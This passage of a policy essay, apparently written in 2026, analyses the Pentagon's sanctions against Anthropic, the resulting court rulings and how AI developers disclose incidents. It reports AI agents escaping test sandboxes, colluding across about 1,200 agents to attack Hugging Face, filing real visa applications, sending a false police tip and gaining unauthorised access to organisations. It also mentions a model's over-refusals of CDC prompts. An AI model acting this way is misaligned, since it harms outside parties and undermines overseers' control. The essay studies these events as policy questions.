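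Michael had set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo the day before. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic wanted a say in operational decisions, and that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its limits. In a later sworn statement, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, it is a serious objection, because a commander can't wait for a supplier's permission. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, likewise argued in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that "a private permission structure" could not hold operational control.

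### What a retaliation claim has to prove

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids officials to punish people or companies for lawful speech. In the federal courts covering California, a plaintiff who alleges retaliation must prove three elements:

1. The plaintiff engaged in speech or other activity that the Constitution protects.
2. The officials' action would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing.
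3. The speech was a substantial motivating factor in the action.

The burden then shifts to the officials, who must show that they would have done the same without the speech, not just that they could have.

The second element is whether the action would deter a hypothetical ordinary speaker, so a plaintiff need not have fallen silent. Otherwise, a company willing to sue would lose because it had not been deterred. A court can therefore find that an action chills speech even if no one has said less. That is a much weaker finding than the one needed to show that developers disclose fewer risks.

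Lin provisionally blocked the sanctions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She held that the company's statements about AI in war and surveillance were protected speech even though they arose from a contract negotiation. The government did not dispute the second element of the retaliation claim. On motive, she relied on timing and on what officials had written. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown, and officials raised the designation only after the dispute became public.

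The government replied that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin found that officials' conduct contradicted this. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to use a law meant for companies essential to national defence. By the time of the ruling, the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could access a model already running on military systems, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

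When the government acts as a buyer or employer, courts give it more freedom and weigh the speaker's rights against the government's practical needs. Lin decided that this test did not apply, because officials had gone far beyond ending a contract, and that Anthropic would win under it anyway. She wrote that they had made a public example of the company. A public example works by deterring others, here presumably other AI companies and defence contractors. This is the strongest support from any court for the idea that officials meant to discourage other developers from speaking. She inferred it from their posts and documents, and no official testified to such a purpose.

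### The appeals court disagrees

The Pentagon had also relied on a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), and Anthropic challenged that designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8 the court refused to suspend it. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against interference with how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. MeriTalk quotes their remark that Anthropic "does not show that its speech has been chilled" while the case was under way.

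On September 25, the court upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority only had to find that Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. It also found that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never touched the model again, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

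| | District court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | Section 3252 of the military code | FASCSA |
| Whose conduct can create a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person", hostile or not |
| Why officials acted | Anthropic criticised them in public | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect on speech | Would deter an ordinary speaker | No sign in April that Anthropic had been deterred |
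| Result | Sanctions unlawful, with a permanent injunction | Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

The different laws explain most of the disagreement over what counts as a risk. The majority accepted that Section 3252 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none, but it read FASCSA as not requiring one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also required a bad motive.

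The courts also disagree about motive, and the choice of law doesn't help explain that disagreement. The majority found no connection between the designation and Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with a memo in which Michael complained about the press. But Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without being sanctioned, and Hegseth announced this sanction as the deadline for accepting his terms expired. Anthropic's refusal of those terms and the publicity probably both contributed. The refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, while anger at the publicity better explains why officials tried to stop everyone else from doing business with it.

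On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018. The FASCSA designation still stands, but contractors need to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

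### Whether the designation punished disclosure

If Lin is right, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its public statements, including that its model was not reliable enough for certain tasks. Amodei had been telling Michael the same thing privately since December without consequence. A developer that accepts her account might keep telling officials about its models' weaknesses but stop telling everyone else. If the appeals court is right, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for restricting how its model could be used. A developer could then disclose as much as it liked, as long as it didn't impose such restrictions.

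On either account, no system card or test result triggered the designation. The more direct lesson for rivals is about safeguards. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes "invites a supply-chain risk designation". They served under both parties, though the best known, such as Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, served under Democrats.

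The refusals that the appeals court cited should worry developers more than the contract dispute does. The California record describes what appears to be the same incident, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency was dissatisfied with the outcome. Although Anthropic had treated the refusals as a technical fault, they became evidence that the company was a national security risk. A company that publishes how often its model wrongly refuses requests gives officials the same kind of evidence.

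### What the briefs say about chilling

People and groups outside a lawsuit can submit amicus briefs to inform the judges. The Clearinghouse's docket lists 15 briefs for Anthropic on April 22 alone, and one for the government at that stage. Anthropic's supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, Catholic theologians, former service secretaries and 149 former judges. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, also signed a brief supporting Anthropic.

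The most relevant brief came from employees of OpenAI and Google, writing for themselves and not their employers. Lin counted 38 signatories, and Mint's *'Unprecedented and unlawful'* reports that they included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) quotes their warning that the designation would "chill open deliberation in our field" about the risks and benefits of AI. The employees also defended Anthropic's limits on the merits, writing that the best current systems could not safely handle fully autonomous lethal targeting and that, without a law covering such uses, developers' own restrictions are a vital safeguard.

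The signatories know their field, and they took Anthropic's side although it competes with their employers. But they made a prediction and, as far as the published quotations show, gave no example of a researcher who had dropped a paper or softened a finding. The sanction did not deter them from signing, but it may have deterred colleagues who did not sign, and nobody can count those. Staff at large companies also have more protection than the founder of a small company that sells mostly to the government.

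Contractors' groups described more concrete harm to Lin. They said that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and feared that officials could do the same to them without any findings or process. Technology industry associations also supported Anthropic in Washington, in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). A sanction like this is more frightening when it comes as a surprise, and the government gave Anthropic no chance to answer the memo before acting on it. Lin thought that the company could easily have corrected the memo's main technical error.

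No rival developer appears on the D.C. Circuit docket in its own name. Fear could explain that, but so could a reluctance to pay lawyers to help a competitor, or a preference for leaving the matter to trade associations. OpenAI reached its own Pentagon deal within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks, yet Altman wrote on X that enforcing the designation would be very bad for the industry and the country, and that he had told the Pentagon so. His willingness to say this about an agency OpenAI had just signed with suggests that the company was not afraid.

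The court record isn't enough to determine whether developers disclosed less. The government compiled most of it to justify its decision, so it contains good evidence of officials' motives but almost none of how developers decide what to publish. Neither side had a reason in this litigation to request drafts of a system card or internal messages about them.

### Anthropic's warnings as evidence against it

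Lawyers can usually quote a party's own statements against it, so a developer that publishes warnings about AI gives its opponents material they can quote. Anthropic's opponents have used some of its warnings.

The government's certified record for the California case includes Amodei's January essay and his New York Times interview. Together they take up 137 of its first 255 pages, which cover the Pentagon's decision. Michael's memo cites public statements by Amodei and others associated with the company as a reason to distrust it, so the essay and interview were more than background, even if officials included them mainly to show that the dispute was public.

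Government lawyers also quoted a February 27 message to staff in which Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon "safety theater" and accused both of lying about it. The Information, a technology news site, published the message on March 4, a day after the formal designation, so Lin found no sign that it had influenced the decision. Managers at other companies may still conclude that frank internal messages can end up in a government's court filing. That could discourage staff from writing down bad news, which would limit what their employer can disclose.

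The clearest case of treating warnings as admissions came in November. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the think tank urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world. The argument has some force under the standard the appeals court applied. If judges ask only whether officials had a reasonable fear, a company that has described the danger itself will struggle to call the fear unreasonable. At the hearing in May, two judges had already suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor could together justify the designation (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

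The argument is weak because it applies to every developer. Anthropic has warned about frontier models in general, and the government conceded that rivals' models are just as opaque. Taken seriously, the warnings would justify excluding every developer or none. In practice, officials can use the argument only against a company that has published warnings, even if a rival sells equally dangerous models.

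In the earlier model, this tactic raises the cost of publishing, $c$, most of all for a company with a long record of candour. The size of the increase depends on whether the tactic persuades judges. The think tank is not a party to the case, it filed its brief after the September ruling, and published accounts of that ruling don't show the majority relying on Anthropic's warnings about catastrophic risk. A lawyer advising a developer would probably mention the tactic but worry more about customers and investors suing over the same statements.

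### The export-control directive of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive to Anthropic, and the company disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers. The department lifted the directive on June 30. Export controls limit which foreign countries, companies and people may receive a technology. Anthropic may have switched off the models for Americans too because an online seller may not be able to tell quickly which users the limits cover.

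Before the directive, another company had reported a way around the models' safeguards. On one account, the department had learned that protections on a very capable model could fail, and it stopped supply until the problem was under control. On the other, the directive was another action against a company that the administration was already fighting in two courts. It came less than a month after the May hearing and was far harsher than the quiet cooperation that usually follows a report of a security flaw.

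The security account fits the facts better. The directive lasted 18 days, whereas Hegseth had called his decision final. The administration had also been working with Anthropic on the Mythos line since April, when Amodei and White House officials discussed how to collaborate on it. Officials who wanted only to hurt the company could have done so without a reported flaw, as the Pentagon had shown. But a real flaw does not rule out a political motive for such a severe response. The best test would be whether the department treats a comparable flaw in a rival's model the same way.

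Another company's report, not Anthropic's own disclosures, led to the directive. Even so, a company that keeps its 2023 promise to the White House to share information about attempts to get around safeguards now has reason to fear that the information will reach officials and lead them to take its best models off the market. It may also suspect a rival's motives for reporting a flaw, and give outside testers less access.

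But the theory of disclosure also suggests that a company gains less by hiding a flaw if rivals are likely to find and report it anyway. Officials could strengthen the incentive to disclose by treating developers that report their own flaws more gently than developers whose flaws others reveal.

### What developers published afterwards

Anthropic stayed vocal after the designation. On April 7, five weeks after the Pentagon's formal letter, it announced Project Glasswing, which uses its new Mythos model to defend computer systems. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use the model. The briefings led officials to work with Anthropic again. Lin cites news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, although Trump had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

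A dangerous capability thus improved Anthropic's standing with parts of the same government that had called it an adversary. The episode is weak evidence about candour in general, because officials wanted a model that could find software flaws. But Anthropic kept publishing misalignment findings after both sanctions, and Meta, OpenAI and Google published unfavourable results about Muse Spark, Astra and Argon after the designation.

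However, this is a mild test, because Lin's injunction suspended the broadest sanctions within a month. Other developers never saw what those sanctions would have done to Anthropic over a year. Anthropic had feared losing between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars across the company in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the sanctions. Instead its revenue grew, as government lawyers pointed out when they denied that the designation had damaged its reputation. Lin gave the growth little weight because her injunction was by then in force. A rival would learn from this that a large company can survive an attack by the Pentagon if it wins quickly in court, but would learn much less about what happens to a company that loses or can't afford to sue.

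## Incidents developers reported in 2026, and the investigations that followed

The measures against Anthropic grew out of a contract dispute and a flaw that another company reported. In the summer of 2026 officials gained a stronger reason to look into developers, because AI agents under test began reaching other people's computer systems. A developer that finds such a case can file an incident report, a notice to an authority or the public that a model caused or nearly caused harm. Unlike a test result in a system card, an incident usually involves an outsider with its own records and press office, so a developer that stays silent can't count on the matter staying secret.

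### The cases and who revealed them

The largest case involved Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. OpenAI's agents attacked it between July 11 and 13, during a test of their hacking ability, and Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report and Fortune's coverage. It said so publicly the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its role quickly, but it had little to gain from silence, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was presumably looking for the attacker.

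The detailed account came five weeks later, on August 26, when OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the attack. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined in the attack. These findings are unflattering to OpenAI, and METR could hardly have learned them without the company's cooperation.

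Anthropic published its first report on July 30. It had reviewed transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. OpenAI's admission nine days earlier probably prompted the review, and Anthropic urged other developers to check their records too. Of the summer's cases, these come closest to voluntary disclosure, because the three organisations had apparently said nothing in public.

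On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) pointed out that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose. In September Anthropic reported a fourth case of its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four of Anthropic's cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation, but an error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

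In its second disclosure, in late September, OpenAI said its agents had made unplanned contact with US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. The research lab Transluce separately detected a failed attempt to attack the Education Department's website, apparently by OpenAI's agents.

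Anthropic's October cases were milder but more embarrassing. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used that. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

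Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder on July 18, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. Its instructions were not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but they did not explicitly forbid submitting forms, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Anthropic judged that the October cases had "minimal real-world impact", which is probably fair overall, though a false lead in a murder case can waste detectives' time.

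Google and Meta models also escaped internal test environments that summer, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, which gives no dates. Developers often disclosed such escapes weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report published by CNA.

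| Case | When it happened | Company found it | Victim or government told | Made public | By whom first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | – | July 16 (attack); July 21 (OpenAI's part) | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | By July 30 | – | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 in a British test | – | – | The government ran the test | August 4 | UK AI Security Institute |
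| Anthropic: fourth case | – | – | – | September | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: US government websites | Summer | – | – | By September 25 | OpenAI, and Transluce for one site |
| Anthropic: visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 | Anthropic and the State Department |
| Anthropic: false police tip | July 18 | Late September | Week of October 5 | October 9 | Philadelphia police |

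A dash means there is no firm date. In the visa case, Anthropic reported incidents on government websites but did not name the agencies, and a State Department official gave Axios the details the same day.

### Where the time went

The delays that angered officials consist of the time a company takes to notice what its model did and the time it then takes to tell someone. In the October cases, most of the delay was in noticing.

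The police tip went unnoticed for more than nine weeks, and the May visa application for about four months or more. Anthropic told the State Department between one and two and a half weeks after finding the incidents, and published a day later. OpenAI took only about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, but an attack that a victim is publicly complaining about is far easier to notice than a form submitted during a routine test, among hundreds of millions of transcripts.

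A developer that goes back through six months of transcripts will find six-month-old incidents, and people will ask why it took so long to report them. A developer that never looks avoids the question because it has nothing to report. By the dates in the table, Anthropic looks like one of the slowest to report, partly because it searched so much.

Anthropic was partly to blame for the second part. OpenAI showed in July that a company can admit responsibility within a day and fill in the details later. According to Curi, Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete. A review can establish how many forms a model sent and whether anyone was hurt, and a premature report can be wrong. But Anthropic did not need to finish its review before telling the State Department that somebody had filed false visa applications on the department's website, and the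 department might have helped it finish sooner.

### The October 9 demand

In early October, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force to oversee AI policy, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On October 9, after Anthropic came forward, the force's leaders gave Axios a statement. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints it in full.

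The force's statement first addressed Anthropic, describing "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and demanding immediate transparency towards the victims and the public, and help for anyone harmed. It then told every developer to disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, repair the damage and prevent a recurrence. Officials called this "not optional" and said they would not tolerate delayed notification, inadequate correction or a failure to take responsibility.

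They did not say what would happen to a company that disobeyed. It is also unclear what made the demand binding. The force referred to the understanding that leading developers had reached with the White House on September 29, but that document is voluntary, and Trump called it only morally binding. Curi and colleagues describe the demand as the end of an approach that had been "voluntary at least in name", though it would be more accurate to say that officials stopped calling the approach voluntary.

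The government also had no system for receiving the reports. A month earlier, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the administration's new framework for advanced models included no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that occurred before a model's release. The White House planned to keep the framework private, and the companies it had consulted were working largely from memory. Developers therefore had no official procedure to follow in September, but in October officials criticised one for reporting too slowly.

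Officials began to fill the gap within a week. On October 15 the task force held its first formal meeting and adopted a charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, to design a reporting process. The next day NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, although officials had insisted a week earlier that reporting was compulsory.

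The new practices help define what counts as an incident or near-miss. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. A near-miss is an event that presented an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of such an incident. Examples include unauthorised communication with outsiders and unauthorised financial transactions.

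The false police tip fits this definition well because it was an unauthorised communication. The definition also covers limits that nobody spelled out, which answers the objection that Anthropic had never forbidden forms. The July cases are harder to classify. The models had been told to attack targets in a simulation, and a human error put real companies within reach. A cautious lawyer might leave such an event out of a report on the grounds that the models never departed from their mandate, though one could also argue that the agents should have noticed that the systems were real. Anthropic published those cases before any definition existed, and it may have disclosed more than the October text would clearly require.

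### "Hiding the ball"

The sharpest complaint against Anthropic was that Amodei attended the September 29 gathering with Trump but did not mention the incidents on government websites. The official who complained to Curi of "hiding the ball" was referring to this. Anthropic told officials about the incidents on Thursday, October 8, and published a post on Friday evening.

The date made the omission worse, because the accord that developers agreed to that day covered, among other things, how they would deal with unintended behaviour by their models. Officials could reasonably feel foolish for celebrating it with a company that found 20 fake visa applications around the same time. Whether the accusation is fair depends on what Amodei knew. The force's statement dates the discovery only to "late September", so staff may have found the forms before the gathering and told him, found them but not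 yet told him, or found them the day after.

The post's Friday evening timing also annoyed people. Curi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI had made a habit of releasing bad news on Friday nights, and that regulators couldn't tell whether the companies were trying to bury it before selling shares or were just inexperienced in Washington. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the Philadelphia police issued a press release about the tip that morning, before Anthropic's report came out. The police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable.

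Anthropic withheld the names of the affected outside organisations because some of them had asked it to. The force had demanded full transparency to the public, so a developer in this position has to refuse either the officials or the victims. A rule could resolve this by letting the company name victims to the government and describe them anonymously to everyone else.

Nobody in these exchanges objected that Anthropic had reported the incidents. That sets them apart from the accusations of fear-mongering.

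### The FTC, the Senate and the states

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on July 21. If Axios is right, the incident reports described here cannot have caused the inquiry, because they all came later.

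The reported incidents do seem to have shaped the FTC's investigation. On October 14 the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for documents or testimony before any lawsuit. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026) reports that each ran to more than 50 pages. They asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as privacy policies and marketing material. The agency planned to make senior executives testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported the next day that an FTC spokesperson had confirmed the subpoenas.

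The request for marketing material suggests a deception theory. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and a company deceives customers when it claims more safety than it provides. A public incident report could be evidence that the safeguards were weaker than advertised, but it could also help the developer, since a company that publishes its failures is harder to accuse of hiding them. Earlier and franker disclosure would generally improve a developer's position in a deception case, provided its advertising was no more confident than its safety reports.

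The agency's next step could matter more for disclosure. Curi's source said that third-party AI organisations would receive demands later, without naming any. An outside evaluator such as METR would be an obvious candidate because it holds records of what went wrong inside the companies. If evaluators' notes become evidence, a developer's lawyers have a reason to admit fewer evaluators or limit what those evaluators write down. The evaluators would also have to pay lawyers, and they have much less money than OpenAI.

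In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios.

On October 14, the day of the FTC's demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment could help the states argue that the company exaggerated its safety. But the core allegation concerns ordinary people using ChatGPT, and the states would probably have sued even if the agents had not escaped.

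On November 5, the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the underlying memo dates from October 13, four days after the demand for immediate reporting. The memo concentrates on foreign states and criminals but also covers corporations engaged in fraud, and it promises guidance on how prosecutors will judge a company's compliance efforts. A lawyer advising a developer on whether to send a report would notice that the Super Intelligence Force had called Anthropic's incidents "fraudulent", even though fraud normally requires an intent to deceive and nobody has suggested that Anthropic told its models to apply for visas.

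On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom of California published proposals that cite the summer's incidents. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown. These measures would apply to companies that kept quiet as well as those that reported, so they would do less to single out companies for being open.

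### Two explanations for the scrutiny

One reading of these events is that the companies that reported most suffered most. OpenAI and Anthropic published the most about their incidents and received the FTC's first demands, although Google's and Meta's models had also escaped. Anthropic searched its own records, told the government what it found, and was publicly rebuked the same day. A rival's chief lawyer could easily conclude that disclosing incidents invites official hostility.

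The evidence for this reading is weaker than it looks. OpenAI and Anthropic also had the worst known incidents, and nobody can say whether their incidents were really worse or whether they looked harder and disclosed more. OpenAI could not have avoided attention by staying silent about the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had already announced it. The FTC inquiry covers other companies, and it probably began before the reports. Four companies are too few to separate the effect of candour from the effect of having attacked somebody.

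The other reading is that officials objected to the delay and the harm, so companies will report faster. This fits what officials said. The Philadelphia police, the official who spoke to Curi and the force in its statement all complained that they had heard too late, and the force ordered everyone to report more.

Comparing Anthropic's cases also supports it. The July incidents were more serious, since its models got into the systems of three organisations, but the administration issued no mandate then. The October incidents involved forms and did little damage, yet they led to a national demand. The differences were that the October victims included government agencies and that Anthropic had attended a White House event beforehand. The comparison is imperfect because the Super Intelligence Force did not exist in July.

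But what officials intended and what companies learn from it can differ. A small extension of the earlier model shows how. Suppose a company knows about an old incident. Reporting it costs $c$. If the company hides it, outsiders find out anyway with probability $q$, and the company then pays a larger amount $h$ because it concealed what it knew. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

$$c < qh.$$

If being caught hiding an incident would do a company four times as much harm ($h$) as disclosing it ($c$), the company should report whenever the chance of exposure exceeds 25%. Threatening companies that conceal incidents raises $h$ and encourages reporting, while denouncing a company that has just come forward raises $c$ and discourages it. If a government doubles both, the threshold stays at 25%.

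The model also has to cover a company that has not searched its records. Outsiders may still find the incident, and the company will lose some amount $k$ for not having known, which is presumably smaller than $h$. Take $c = 1$, $h = 4$, $k = 2$ and $q = 0.3$. A company that searches and finds an incident will report it and lose 1, because concealing it would carry an expected loss of 1.2. A company that doesn't search has an expected loss of only 0.6.

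Officials can change this in three ways. They can treat companies that report their own incidents more gently, and in the example halving $c$ is enough to give searching the lower expected loss. They can blame companies for failing to notice, as the Philadelphia police did, which raises $k$. Or they can make victims and researchers more likely to speak up. At $q = 0.6$, a company that doesn't search has an expected loss of 1.2, so searching is the better choice even without leniency.

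These figures are invented, and they leave out a developer's own wish to find faults. But they suggest that complaints about delay encourage a company to report the incidents it knows about, while giving it mixed reasons to look for others. Measuring delay from the day a company discovers an incident would remove much of the problem. The force condemned delayed notification in its statement but didn't define it.

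Outsiders were first to reveal the Hugging Face attack, the British test, the police tip and the attempt on the Education Department's website. That is a high proportion of the known cases, but it may overstate $q$ because it leaves out any incident that the company concealed and nobody else noticed. A safer guess is that exposure is likely when a model attacks an organisation with a good security team and unlikely when it fills in a form.

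Who receives the reports may also matter. Emil Michael, who is designing the process, wrote the Pentagon memo calling Anthropic a risk. Andrew Ferguson, who co-chairs the force, also chairs the FTC, so a developer that reports an incident to the force is reporting to a group that includes the head of the agency investigating it. The two jobs may be formally separate, but a company would want written assurance of that. AI companies do not regard the administration's process as straightforward, according to Curi, and the industry has been pressing for clarity.

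### A softer line in November

On November 12 the force asked agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays Bloomberg. Officials reasoned that the old standards for regulatory action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information. Bloomberg called this a shift, since the force had threatened developers with unspecified consequences a month earlier.

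This was the closest the administration came in 2026 to accepting that fear of enforcement suppresses reports, though Bloomberg's source was an unnamed official. The government had tried the opposite approach a few weeks earlier.

Accounts differ on whom the relief would protect. Bloomberg says the aim is to get AI companies to report serious incidents. The Reuters report carried by CNA, based on a statement from an administration spokesperson, describes ways to encourage critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to come forward without fear of legal consequences. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, also describes protection for companies whose defences AI attacks had overwhelmed. Because the on-the-record statement and Geller's account agree, the relief probably covers the victims of AI attacks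 more clearly than the developers whose models carry them out.

If so, it would affect developers only indirectly. A bank that no longer fears a fine for poor security is more likely to report that an AI agent broke in, which raises the chance that a developer's incident becomes known. A developer that reported first would still face the same consequences. Michael also told the meeting about progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, but these rested on a request to agencies rather than a rule, and the FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place.

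### What developers disclosed after October

Anthropic continued to address the subject after the rebuke. In its October report it said it had restricted some kinds of internet access for models being tested, and Curi reports that the company was working with the force on the new process. By late October it had also publicly filed to sell shares, according to a photo caption in Hoefer's article. A company selling shares can face lawsuits from investors if it leaves out a serious risk, so Anthropic's continued candour could be due as much to legal advice as to conviction.

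On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its latest model by six weeks. According to Johnson, Amodei wrote that the filters meant to catch misuse did not meet the standard that more capable models require, and that without better safeguards the model was more likely to help bad actors or take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of the model, and Amodei said the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

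This disclosure is valuable because Anthropic admitted a weakness in its safeguards before release and said something about how it used a powerful model internally, a subject on which developers have published little. It also flatters the company, which reported its own restraint along with the danger. Amodei wrote that he hoped the example would push competitors towards similar practices. He also proposed legislation that would let the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a federal testing centre formerly called CAISI, decide when training should pause.

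The announcement can't show that officials' complaints made Anthropic disclose incidents faster, because it concerns a model that had not yet been released rather than an incident the company had discovered and had to report. Testing this would require another incident with known dates of discovery and notice, so that the gap between them could be compared with the one to two and a half weeks in the visa case.

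About six weeks after the report that the FTC would send demands to third-party organisations, Anthropic said it had given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture access to its models similar to an employee's. The prospect of investigators reading an evaluator's files did not stop Anthropic from letting evaluators in. But Amodei had promised embedded evaluators in September, and breaking that promise would have been awkward. What the evaluators are free to write down and publish will be more informative than the fact that they have access.

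Johnson notes that the November midterm elections followed a broad backlash against AI, and that the new Democratic majority in the House planned to make regulation a priority. Developers planning for 2027 had to consider what a House committee would ask about incidents they had kept quiet, as well as what the White House would say about the ones they reported.

The White House and the developers met again in early December. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies agreed to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee that will judge whether they follow the September accord is due to meet by January 31, 2027.

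## Laws that require disclosure and protect those who report

The White House had no statute to back its October 2026 demand that developers report incidents. California had a law requiring such reports, New York and Illinois had passed similar laws, and the European Union had a code of practice backed by its AI Act. Each makes some disclosures mandatory. Whether that protects a developer from hostile officials depends on which findings must be disclosed and what officials may do with the reports.

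### What a legal duty changes

Anthropic made the main argument for requiring disclosure by law when it endorsed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. It argued that, without the law, competition would give developers growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes as models became more powerful. It said that the law would require every large developer to publish, so none would be at a competitive disadvantage for doing so.

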